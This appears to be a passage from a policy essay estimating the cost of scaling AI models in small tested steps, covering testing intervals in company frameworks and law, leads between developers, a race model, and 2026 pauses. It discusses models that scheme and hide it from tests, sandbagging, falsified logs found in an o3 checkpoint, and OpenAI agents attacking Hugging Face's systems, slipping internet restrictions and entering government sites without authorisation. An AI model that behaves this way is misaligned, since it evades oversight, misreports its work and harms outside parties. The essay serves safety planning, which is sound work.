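These are medians of wide distributions. The 60-to-90-day figures assume that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to a model, an assumption Lifland calls generous. The 14-day figures assume that the company follows the rule throughout the period when AI takes over its own development. Anthropic had also said it would postpone one pre-training run by six weeks while research continued. Lifland estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

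The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains why a 14-day wait adds weeks of delay and a six-week postponement only days. The model forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. In it, software improves through experiments, at a rate that depends on the compute available for them, the labour available to code them, and the researchers' judgement about which ones to run. AI supplies a growing share of the coding and later of the judgement, so better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A waiting period weakens this feedback loop in every cycle.

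The size of the effect follows from a short calculation, which is a simplification and not part of the published model. Each time better AI makes research 1% faster, a developer with a waiting period of L gets that gain L later and falls behind by about 1% of L. Adding up all the small gains gives

delay ≈ L × ln(final research speed / initial research speed)

If AI doubles the speed of research, the delay is 0.7 waiting periods. It rises to one waiting period if research is 2.7 times as fast, and to two if it is 7.4 times as fast. Lifland's estimates for the 14-day rule are one and two waiting periods, which fit speed-ups of about 2.7 and 7.4 times. The formula overstates the delay for long waits, and as expected, his estimates for 60 to 90 days are slightly lower relative to the length of the wait.

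The formula also shows that holds add time at every stop, while the waiting periods of successive models overlap. In the 64-fold example at r = 2, five twelve-week holds add 60 weeks. A twelve-week waiting period adds about 8 weeks if AI doubles the speed of research over the scale-up, and about the same at r = 1.41. As with any overlap, a larger model may already exist before anyone has finished examining the last one. But the newest model is not yet helping to design its successor, work that would give a scheming model a good opportunity to do harm.

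### How far to trust these estimates

The waiting-period estimates, including the two-month figure, depend on a forecast of how much AI will speed up AI research. If the speedup is small, the delay is close to zero. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage because the rule has the largest effect where progress is fastest and most dangerous, and people who doubt that AI will accelerate research should expect to lose little from it.

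METR's finding at Anthropic offers a partial check on Lifland's estimate. If AI caused all of the doubling in pace, a 75-day waiting period over the same time would have added about seven weeks, or three to twelve across the reported interval. That is the same order of magnitude as Lifland's estimate, but METR concludes only that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. There is less evidence about later years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) suggests that the length of tasks AI can complete is too poorly defined to settle a key parameter in such forecasts, and recommends measuring directly how much AI helps researchers. The date of a speed-up matters less, because by the formula the waiting period adds the same two months for a speed-up of a given size, whether it takes one year or five to arrive.

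The assumption that every small improvement has to wait is weaker. Amodei's proposal covers models with significantly greater capabilities. A developer taking small steps might never train a model significantly better than its predecessor, and could then use each one for research immediately. To prevent this, the rule would have to compare a new model with the last one that finished its wait. The company could also shorten the delay, for example by running many more copies of the older model.

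Lags also have little effect at first, because last quarter's model is nearly as useful as this quarter's until progress speeds up. A cap on the share of compute used for capability research slows progress immediately because it leaves less compute for experiments, while a lag only makes the AI assistants that run them somewhat less capable. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the rapid, AI-driven phase of progress by a year, several times as long as Lifland's figures for a waiting period. elifland and romeo would ideally combine a cap with a lag.

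The estimate for the six-week postponement has a different weakness. The AI Futures Model normally multiplies all the training compute a developer has accumulated by the current efficiency of its software. If accumulated compute grows fivefold a year, skipping six weeks leaves a gap of about 20% of the total at that time. A year later the total is five times as large, so the gap is only 4%. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the developer makes up that 4% in less than six days. After 18 months, the remaining delay is less than three days. This rough calculation isn't Lifland's, but it shows how a six-week postponement can cause a delay of only a few days in such a model.

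This multiplication treats old training runs as if they had used new algorithms. In practice, a developer has to train again to benefit from a better method, and some improvements require a new base model. Everything that depends on that base would arrive up to six weeks late. Lifland thinks the model underestimates the delay, but only slightly. GPT-5 is some evidence that the underestimate is small, since OpenAI surpassed GPT-4.5 mainly by improving post-training on a smaller model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic also kept releasing products around the time of its postponement.

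*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a longer delay because it assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as the compute for experiments allows. Under that assumption, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the task lengths AI can handle. If all of a developer's compute stopped growing for six weeks, the eventual delay would be about six weeks. Postponing a single run while experiments continue is a much milder measure, so the two results don't conflict, but they show that the delay depends heavily on whether experiments continue.

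In the simple schedule, five postponements of six weeks would add 30 weeks to the 64-fold example. They would add perhaps two weeks if each delayed progress by only the 2 to 3 days that Lifland estimates. A developer committed to small steps should expect a delay closer to 30 weeks, because in the AI Futures Model better algorithms and post-training make up most of the lost time, and this developer would have to stop and test those gains as well.

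## Testing intervals in company frameworks and law

Written testing intervals are the closest frontier developers have come to small-step scaling. Most appear in frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies on when to test models for dangerous capabilities and what to do with the results. The early frameworks gave the interval as a number, such as a twofold or fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since replaced those numbers with calendar dates, release dates or the company's own judgement.

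### Anthropic's fourfold interval and sixfold buffer

In 2023, Anthropic committed to testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It expected that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) explains that the company measured the fourfold increase from the last model it had tested. A series of small releases would therefore still require a test once their combined increase in effective compute reached fourfold.

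Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous. If a model falls just short of triggering them, it is at two thirds of the dangerous level by the next test, after a fourfold increase. Testing must then finish before the model grows another 1.5-fold. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year (fivefold from more training compute and threefold from better algorithms), that growth takes about eight weeks. It can be much quicker within a single run. In a 16-week run, compute grows 1.5-fold in the two weeks after week 4, or in the four weeks after week 8. The buffer thus allowed for a month of testing between runs or late in a run, but not early in one.

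A buffer of this size suits an ability that stays visible as it grows, such as helping someone build a weapon. For scheming, it works only if H/V is at least 6, meaning that the first signs appear at no more than a sixth of the effective compute at which a model can hide them. If the ratio is smaller, the developer has to treat the component abilities of scheming, such as recognising a test, as the warning. Anthropic's tests at the time covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and autonomy.

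The 2023 policy also contained a 1% figure for elicitation. Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if it could do certain harmful things immediately, or after extra post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. This was partly because thieves could fine-tune a stolen model. For a run like GPT-4.5's, 1% would be about $3.9 million, which pays for a great deal of prompting and fine-tuning on a finished model. It may not be enough for a raw checkpoint, since even the light post-training of Olmo 3 took 2.3% as much compute as its pre-training. Anthropic promised to fine-tune models it tested mid-run, and said it might move to full fine-tuning for more dangerous ones.

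### From three months to six

In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter cycle had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive ones and better methods. Anthropic also replaced the 1% and sixfold figures with requirements that testers match a real attacker's effort and informally estimate how further scaling would change the results. The company had found that specific methods soon go out of date, and it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer.

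The revised procedure in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) began with a quick assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to be tested comprehensively. A model met this standard if it had improved on automated tests in risky fields as much as it would have from a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation gains had accumulated. Anthropic measured these gains in time because it had no good way to express them as compute. Models that met the standard got a comprehensive assessment, ideally finished within about a month, and the rest needed no further testing.

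When tests are scheduled by calendar interval, faster progress allows larger increases in compute between them. Anthropic's current policy gives the example of a ninefold increase in effective compute in a normal year, which would become 81-fold if progress doubled in speed. The table also includes the 15-fold rate used above.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Growth in three months | Growth in six months | Time to grow fourfold |
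|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 1.7-fold | 3-fold | 33 weeks |
| 15-fold | 2-fold | 3.9-fold | 27 weeks |
| 81-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold | 16 weeks |

At 15-fold growth, lengthening the testing interval from three months to six raises r from about 2 to nearly 4. If scheming is visible over a twofold range, the chance that a scheduled test falls within that range drops from 100% to about 50%. The longer interval is worthwhile only if the better tests catch about twice as many cases as the rushed ones. That is possible, because weak elicitation can miss a lot. But the longer interval does more harm for scheming than for the abilities Anthropic had in mind, because a late test can still find those abilities but may never find scheming that has become hidden.

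The 81-fold row may be closer to present conditions than it looks, because METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. At that pace, the fourfold trigger would occur every 16 weeks, well before the six-month trigger.

However, Anthropic no longer has the fourfold trigger. It rewrote its policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, in force since July 2026, contains no compute interval. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks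 of these kinds. The policy does not quantify "significantly".

These deadlines are for publication, so testing may happen more often. They also leave gaps, because a report may describe the company's models as they stood 30 days before publication. If staff begin using a model the day after that cutoff, its own report could come nearly seven months later, provided that Anthropic sees no significant extra risk in it. At 15-fold growth, the newest model could by then have almost five times as much effective compute.

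In another respect, the policy now addresses scheming more directly. In 2023 Anthropic left the problem of deceptive models to later versions of the policy. Anthropic now considers whether a model could sabotage the company's work, for example by manipulating how its successors are trained or the evidence about their safety.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set the shortest compute interval of the three companies' frameworks. OpenAI planned to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. It would test checkpoints during training as well as finished models. The provision for breakthroughs was far-sighted, since reasoning models later improved greatly without much more training compute.

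OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tied testing to deployments instead. The company now tests every frontier model it plans to release and any agent, even one used only internally, that substantially advances what AI can do. It tests again after a significant change in how people can use a model, or when a minor update turns out to be unexpectedly capable. If its forecasts suggest that a model could cause severe harm before release, it picks a suitable checkpoint to test during development. OpenAI explained that reasoning methods let it release better models more often with less training, so it needed automated tests that could keep up, with periodic in-depth studies to check them.

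The 2025 framework also addresses sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. If OpenAI finds that a model is doing this, it will either find a way to elicit the model's real ability or assume a cautious upper limit for it. This lets OpenAI act before it has overcome the deception, but it still has to detect the sandbagging.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. Under this framework, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under EU rules. Between full assessments, OpenAI may run lighter tests, for instance when it updates a model.

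The same document divides the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. A Tier 1 model shows basic awareness of its situation when testers try to elicit it, and deceives only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade many detection methods, including monitors that read its reasoning. No tier describes a model that schemes clumsily without being prompted, which is the stage that scaling in small steps is meant to reveal. OpenAI calls most of these definitions exploratory, so it could still add such a tier.

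In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised an adequate safety buffer but did not give the buffer's size. If its buffer had been sixfold, like Anthropic's, a sixfold testing interval would have left no room for training to continue during a test. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind replaced both numbers with a commitment to test its most powerful models regularly. It would set the alert level for each test to flag any model that might become dangerous before the next round. This sensibly connects the interval to the risk, but outsiders can't check whether "regularly" is often enough.

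### Intervals in law

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks signatories to choose and justify their own trigger points for lighter tests. They may base these on measures such as time, training compute, stage of development, user access or inference compute. Including inference compute is valuable because it covers steps that involve no training. The Code sets no numbers for these trigger points, but it does set a fixed interval for reports. Signatories update the report on a model that is among their most capable at least every six months, with the exceptions that OpenAI lists.

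California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. Like the EU's six-month interval, this one applies to reporting, so a developer could meet it without testing at any particular increase in compute. The focus on internal use is still helpful, because a scheming model could do harm inside the company long before release.

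### Testing at a step and stopping there

A developer that only has to test at each step may keep training while it waits for the results, but one that has to stop at each step may not continue until the results have arrived and are acceptable. These pauses account for most of the time that small steps add, such as the 20 weeks from five four-week holds in the 64-fold example.

Anthropic and OpenAI adopted rules to test, and reserved stopping for bad results. Anthropic had designed its buffer precisely so that training could continue. If a test set off the alarm, the company would first check whether it already had the safeguards for the next level of danger. If it did, it would activate them and carry on. If it didn't, it would pause training and investigate:

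- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a new one and update its policy before continuing.
- If the model was close to the dangerous level, training would wait for the safeguards.
- If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down its weights, and senior staff would consider deleting them.

A company could therefore avoid the pause by preparing its safeguards early, which shifted much of the burden from lost time to preparation. According to Anthropic, about 8% of its employees worked on security or related areas by May 2024. Anthropic had also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

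Under the 2025 version, Anthropic would treat a model as having crossed a dangerous threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. This rule is better for scheming, because it is hard to show that a model is below the threshold if the model recognises its tests. But the rule required stronger safeguards, not an automatic halt, and if the safeguards weren't ready, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve temporary ones.

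One footnote in that version describes something close to scaling in small steps. If a model was just below a threshold, the responsible officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the safeguards were ready. The steps would have shrunk only near a threshold, so earlier models would not have been affected. Anthropic's present policy has no such provision, and its firmest commitments to delay development depend on what competitors do.

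OpenAI set a higher threshold for stopping in 2023. It would not develop a model further if the risk was still "critical", its highest level, after safeguards. A forecast of critical risk could also trigger a halt. In one of the framework's examples, staff expect critical hacking ability within six months because of a better prompting technique, and the company halts training of the model concerned until it has safeguards. The 2025 framework required staff to halt further development at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Because OpenAI writes that standard itself, it has considerable influence over how long the halt lasts.

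OpenAI paused some training over its Astra model in August 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for tightening safeguards throughout training. OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there was preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI held back its largest planned run, paused reinforcement learning for planned products for two weeks, and made many other research jobs wait until they met a tougher security standard.

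OpenAI's pause shows that a leading developer can stop work on its most important model, at least briefly. But OpenAI gave an incident and a warning about one ability as its reasons, and neither depended on a testing interval. A company that stops only for such reasons can still take a large step before the first warning. It may also have to design its safeguards during the pause, and Axios reported that OpenAI intended to rewrite its framework as well.

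### A large gain below the trigger

Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how much a model can improve without reaching a fourfold trigger. Anthropic released it in June 2024, about three months after Claude 3 Opus, its previous best model. In an internal test, models had to fix bugs in software projects or add features to them, working from written descriptions. Claude 3 Opus solved 38% of the problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64%. Anthropic nevertheless determined that the new model had not reached the fourfold increase that would have required the company's full set of tests.

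Anthropic tested the model anyway for dangerous abilities in weapons, hacking and autonomy, and concluded that the model needed no stronger safeguards. The company said that regular tests before a release were worthwhile even when its policy did not require them.

One explanation is that fourfold is a large step, and a model can become much more useful within it. Another is that the measure was wrong, because loss on test data, which Anthropic had suggested as a gauge of effective compute, can miss gains from post-training. The later method, based on automated tests in risky fields including coding, would have been more likely to detect this improvement. We can't tell from one pair of scores whether the measured gain would have reached fourfold.

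The calendar rule gave better protection in this case. Under the three-month interval then in force, a test of Anthropic's most capable model would have been due around the time of the release. Under the six-month interval that Anthropic adopted that October, the test could have waited until September.

### Whether frequent releases are small steps

Companies now release models so often that their releases might already serve as small steps. As a rough check, GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. OpenAI released a series of numbered updates between the two, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6.

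If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, as assumed earlier, it would have grown about 19-fold over the 13 months, and a doubling would correspond to 4 points on the index. To compare this gain with the written intervals, the table shows how many tests each rule would have required over that period and the chance that one would fall in a visible range of width 2. It assumes that every test covers the newest model.

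| Rule | Tests required | Chance of a test in the visible range |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling (OpenAI, 2023) | 4 | 100% |
| Every fourfold increase (Anthropic, 2023 to 2025) | 2 | 50% |
| Every sixfold increase (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 1 | 39% |
| Every three months | 4 | 100% |
| Every six months | 2 | 51% |
| Every numbered release | 7 | 100% if the steps are equal |

Testing at every release would have meant more frequent tests than any of the written intervals required. The average release gained 2.4 points, equivalent to a 1.5-fold increase in effective compute, or 1.4-fold under Anthropic's slower example of ninefold growth a year.

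But the average may hide a large step. If half of the 17 points had come in a single release, that step would have been more than fourfold, and the chance of a test in the visible range would have fallen to 74%. A gain of a few points in a general score would also not have revealed the hacking ability that worried OpenAI in Astra.

A release also differs from a tested step in a more basic way, because a released model has been through safety training, which can remove the visible signs of a problem without removing the cause. A tester who saw only the released version of o3, for example, would have missed nearly all the falsified logs that OpenAI found at a late checkpoint. The newest internal model may also be months ahead of the newest product, and at 15-fold annual growth a three-month lead is about a doubling.

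A release also doesn't oblige the company to wait. The company can be training the next model before it has finished testing the last, and it can continue regardless of what customers discover. Frequent releases do produce a record of how each model behaves in millions of real tasks, which tests can't provide, and customers pay for that use. Releases are therefore a cheap source of evidence about models separated by small steps, but they don't limit the size of the next step.

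If OpenAI had halted training for four weeks after each of the six updates between GPT-5 and Astra, the 13 months between the two models would have grown to about 18 and a half. Two-day automated tests at each update and a single four-week hold before the last step would have added under six weeks.

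## Whether one developer can take small steps while rivals scale faster

Six four-week holds between GPT-5 and Astra would have delayed OpenAI by more than five months without slowing its rivals. A developer that wants to take small steps alone therefore needs to know how large its lead is, how quickly holds would use it up, and what it would lose if a rival moved ahead.

### How far ahead the leader is

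Leads at the frontier are short. Epoch AI finds that the top place on its Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the frontier by about four months. Amodei estimates slightly longer leads. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

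These leads amount to fairly small differences in capability. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a developer seven weeks ahead has about 1.4 times the effective compute of its nearest rival. A four-month lead gives it 2.5 times as much, and a nine-month lead nearly 8 times. So when a typical leader stops to test its newest model at r = 2, a rival may already be training a more capable model than the last one the leader tested.

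Public rankings measure these leads imperfectly because they include only released models. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, published in November, refers to an internal model one generation beyond the newest release, though the two are fairly close in ability. A company can therefore have a stronger model than the one it is ranked on, and it usually doesn't know how much stronger its rivals' unreleased models are.

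### How quickly holds use up a lead

In the 64-fold example, four-week holds add between 4 weeks (r = 8) and 44 weeks (r = 1.41). This delay builds up over more than two and a half years, so the leader does not lose its place at once, although most of that range looks too long for a company that can expect to lead for seven weeks. The table shows when the leader would lose its place if its compute grew fivefold a year between holds and its rival's grew at the same rate without holds.

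| Step ratio r | Total delay | With a 7-week lead | With a 4-month lead | With a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 weeks | Stays ahead | Stays ahead | Stays ahead |
| 4 | 8 weeks | Falls behind in week 97 | Stays ahead | Stays ahead |
| 2 | 20 weeks | Week 52 | Week 129 | Stays ahead |
| 1.41 | 44 weeks | Week 29 | Week 73 | Week 151 |

At r = 2, a developer with only a seven-week lead would keep it for a year. A model normally ranks first for about a seventh of that time, so a rival's lucky discovery or a failed training run would probably determine who leads before the holds did. The holds still matter in the long run because they recur, while good and bad luck roughly cancel out.

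If compute for reinforcement learning doubles about every five weeks, the same leader with the same four-week holds falls behind much sooner, in week 17.

A leader can avoid most of the loss by testing branches while training continues. When one test in ten found a serious problem, the expected delay over five stops was six weeks, just within a seven-week lead. One developer can therefore probably take small tested steps and stay ahead if it keeps training during the tests. If it pauses training to wait for every result, it can't stay ahead for long unless it starts with a lead of about five months.

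### What a developer loses with its lead

The most direct loss is revenue, if customers switch to the best model. Anthropic's results suggest that some do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reports that the company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the second. He considers this disappointing by Anthropic's standards and partly blames weaker models, saying that users disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

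His figures give a rough idea of the cost. Growth of 45% implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion. Revenue for the year to September was $35 billion, which leaves about $6.6 billion for the two quarters before the second quarter. Even if all of that came in the first quarter, revenue must have grown by at least 76% in the second. Another quarter of growth at 76% would have brought in $20.4 billion, $3.6 billion more than Anthropic earned. Not all of this difference is due to the models, because growth tends to slow as a company gets bigger. thezvi also mentions customers' objections to how Anthropic retained data from its Fable model, and a possible summer lull.

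The same figures also contain evidence on the other side. Anthropic's revenue grew by at least 76% in the second quarter, even though the company withheld Mythos from general release for most of that quarter. Customers kept buying its less capable models, although Mythos might have sold even better if it had been released generally.

Some customers also find it hard to leave. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment analyst's note, estimates that benchmark leads have a half-life of 6 to 12 months but argues that switching costs last longer. Companies have built Anthropic's coding agent into the systems they use to test, approve and release software, and a slightly better rival model isn't reason enough to rebuild them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and SpaceX largely to its early focus on business customers. A developer therefore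 seems to lose little revenue if it falls behind for a few weeks, but it can lose billions of dollars if its models are visibly weaker for several months.

Funding also depends on the lead. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue was $67 billion annualized. Anthropic could easily survive a brief loss of customers, since it had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, but after a lasting loss it would still owe most of the $450 billion. Axios warned in June that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion.

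Researchers may leave a company that seems to be falling behind, but caution can also attract them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has tried to recruit joined because of a responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a developer known for careful testing makes up some of what it loses by scaling slowly through easier recruitment. But Amodei is describing his own company, and people who joined while it was growing very fast also had other reasons.

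He also believes that a leader has more influence on how the rest of the industry behaves, and he calls the strategy of using that influence a "race to the top". He concedes in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. In his response to the essay, thezvi uses this concession to argue that if a company can raise standards from second place, or from a shared first place, it has less reason to accelerate the whole field by insisting on being first.

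Finally, a developer that falls behind can no longer study the most capable models, which may be the only ones that show some forms of scheming. But at 15-fold growth, a developer seven weeks behind still has a model with about 70% of the leader's effective compute, and most research on one model should apply to the other. The loss becomes serious only if the developer falls several steps behind, or if models become able to hide their scheming within that gap.

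### What followers get from the leader

A leader uses compute to find out what works, and its followers can often learn the answer without repeating the experiments. They can see from a published benchmark score that a result is possible, and they may learn from a technical report how to reach it. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, and the improvements become public, a follower four months behind needs about 30% less compute to train an equally capable model. Followers also tend to catch up when a leader pauses, because they are repeating work that someone has already shown to be worthwhile.

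They can also distill the leader's model by training on its outputs, as MiniMax allegedly did with Claude. Amodei does not regard distillation as a serious commercial threat, according to iXBT's *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), a Russian-language report. He worries more that a copy will inherit a model's dangerous abilities without the safeguards. But RogerDearnaley, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, thinks Chinese companies have begun to fall behind because Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder for them, and that this is one reason Anthropic now feels able to slow down.

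One case suggests that followers may learn mainly from released models, so that a developer that holds back a release also holds back its followers. Constantin reports that in October 2026 Anthropic said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. This was about eight months after Anthropic first had a model of that class but only about four months after the general release, the usual lag for open-weight models. However, the comparison covers a single skill, and GLM's developer may have reached that level on its own.

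A developer that takes small steps also produces safety information that others can use. If it catches a model scheming and publishes how it did so, its rivals can look for the same signs without training the intermediate models themselves. The results may still be hard to apply, because models made with different data and methods can begin to scheme at different levels of compute. Because the developer pays for all of the testing while everyone benefits, it will do less than would be best for the industry, even if it weighs its own interests correctly.

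### How a lead limits caution in a model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models mathematically how cautious a leading team can be and still win. Several teams race to build the first AI so powerful that its builder wins outright. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

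A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely, but as e rises to 1, a rival's safe victory becomes as bad to it as a disaster.

Suppose that all capabilities are public and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. The second team could win by cutting its precautions, but it would then win with a less safe AI. It has no reason to do this once its own level of precaution, s₂, is down to (1 − e) × s₁, which is the value it places on the leader winning with precaution s₁. The leader can afford to be more careful than the second team by exactly its lead, so s₁ = s₂ + Δ. Solving the two equations gives

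s₁ = min(1, Δ/e)

In the 64-fold example, this means that a leader's room for precautions depends heavily on how it tests. Δ is the leader's lead divided by the delay that full precautions would cause. Five four-week holds add 20 weeks, so a seven-week lead gives Δ = 0.35. A leader that considers losing as bad as a disaster (e = 1) then takes 35% of full precautions. At e = 0.5 it takes 70%, because its rival is also more careful. If the leader overlaps tests with training, and full precautions delay it by only 6 weeks, it takes all of them even at e = 1. This assumes that overlapping tests protect as well as holds do, which is not quite true, because a model can pass the dangerous level while a test is still running.

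More teams make the race more dangerous. If no team knows its own capability or its rivals', each of n teams chooses a level of precaution s = min(1, μ/(ne)). With μ = 2 and e = 1, increasing the number of teams from two to four cuts each team's precautions from full to half.

Surprisingly, disaster becomes more likely in this model when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams and the same values, the chance of avoiding disaster is 100% if nobody knows any capabilities, 67% if each team knows only its own, and 58% if everyone knows everything. A team that knows it is barely ahead drops its precautions, and this outweighs the greater caution of teams that know they are far ahead. Public rankings of AI systems would therefore increase the danger in this model, though they also help regulators and customers, whom the model leaves out.

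The model describes a decisive last stretch better than it describes the race so far. It assumes that a single winner keeps everything, but the top place on Epoch AI's index has changed hands every few weeks, and a developer that loses first place can regain it with its next model. The model also assumes that an AI built without precautions is certain to cause a disaster. If most such systems would not, a rival's victory is less frightening and the leader loses less by being careful.

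### How a leader might divide its lead

An informal model assumes instead that a fairly responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of a reckless one. The reckless company will build something dangerous when it catches up, so the responsible one needs its own AI systems to do research that would protect people against it. The responsible company can use its lead to scale up its models, test them, or put them to work on that research.

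Any week the developer spends scaling its AI assistant, testing it, or putting it to work is lost to the other two. Further scaling makes the assistant more capable, but also more likely to scheme and better at hiding it. Longer testing makes the developer less likely to rely on a scheming assistant, but leaves the assistant less time to work. Close human supervision protects against scheming while the assistant works, but slows the work because people have to keep up with the assistant.

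At 15-fold annual growth, one more doubling of effective compute takes about 13 weeks. If a company with a four-month lead takes that step and then tests for four weeks, it has no time left for the AI to do its work. In the model, a company that starts this work too late can't finish in time with its present AI, so it scales further to get a faster one. This uses up more of the lead and forces it to scale again. For some parameter values, the best plan is to stop scaling early, test the resulting AI briefly, and then let it work with little supervision.

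This conclusion depends on a very large estimate of the work, perhaps 25 to 125 years of ordinary intellectual progress in three months. If the task is smaller, people can supervise it more closely. The conclusion also assumes that stronger models are more inclined to scheme, which nobody has established, and that the company would stop scaling while it was ahead.

The most serious objection is that handing important work to a scheming AI after one month is worse than doing so after six, because in the other five months governments might have acted or the reckless company might have failed. For a developer taking small steps, the more robust lesson is to do most of its testing well before such a deadline. Once the only time it has left is its lead over rivals, each further step leaves less time for everything else.

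### The pauses and delays of 2026

Leading developers slowed themselves down several times in 2026, which gives some evidence of what it costs them.

| Developer | What it stopped or delayed | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June |
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | Several weeks in summer |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for planned products | Two weeks in August, longer for the largest run |
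| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | From September, end unclear |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, newer version out by late November |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

In a reply on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. One was to delay the wider release of Mythos, which only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use until June. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Constantin. But Anthropic's staff could still use the model and train its successor during the delay.

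OpenAI's August pause, which followed the attack on Hugging Face, covered only part of its work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI said in *Pacing our model development* that it had not paused all research or training, and that it had not paused any customer products.

Despite the pause, demand for Astra was so high three weeks later that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed with staff whether rival companies might agree to a voluntary pause. His interest in a joint pause suggests he expected a longer pause to hurt OpenAI if it paused alone.

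OpenAI stopped more of its work in September, after one of its agents exploited a gap in the restrictions on internet access to reach a public chatbot and agents entered government websites without authorisation. The Turkish outlet Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cite this pause as proof of their commitment in a 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, and say it came at a serious competitive cost. They did not put a figure on that cost. Webtekno says it is unclear whether the pause has ended.

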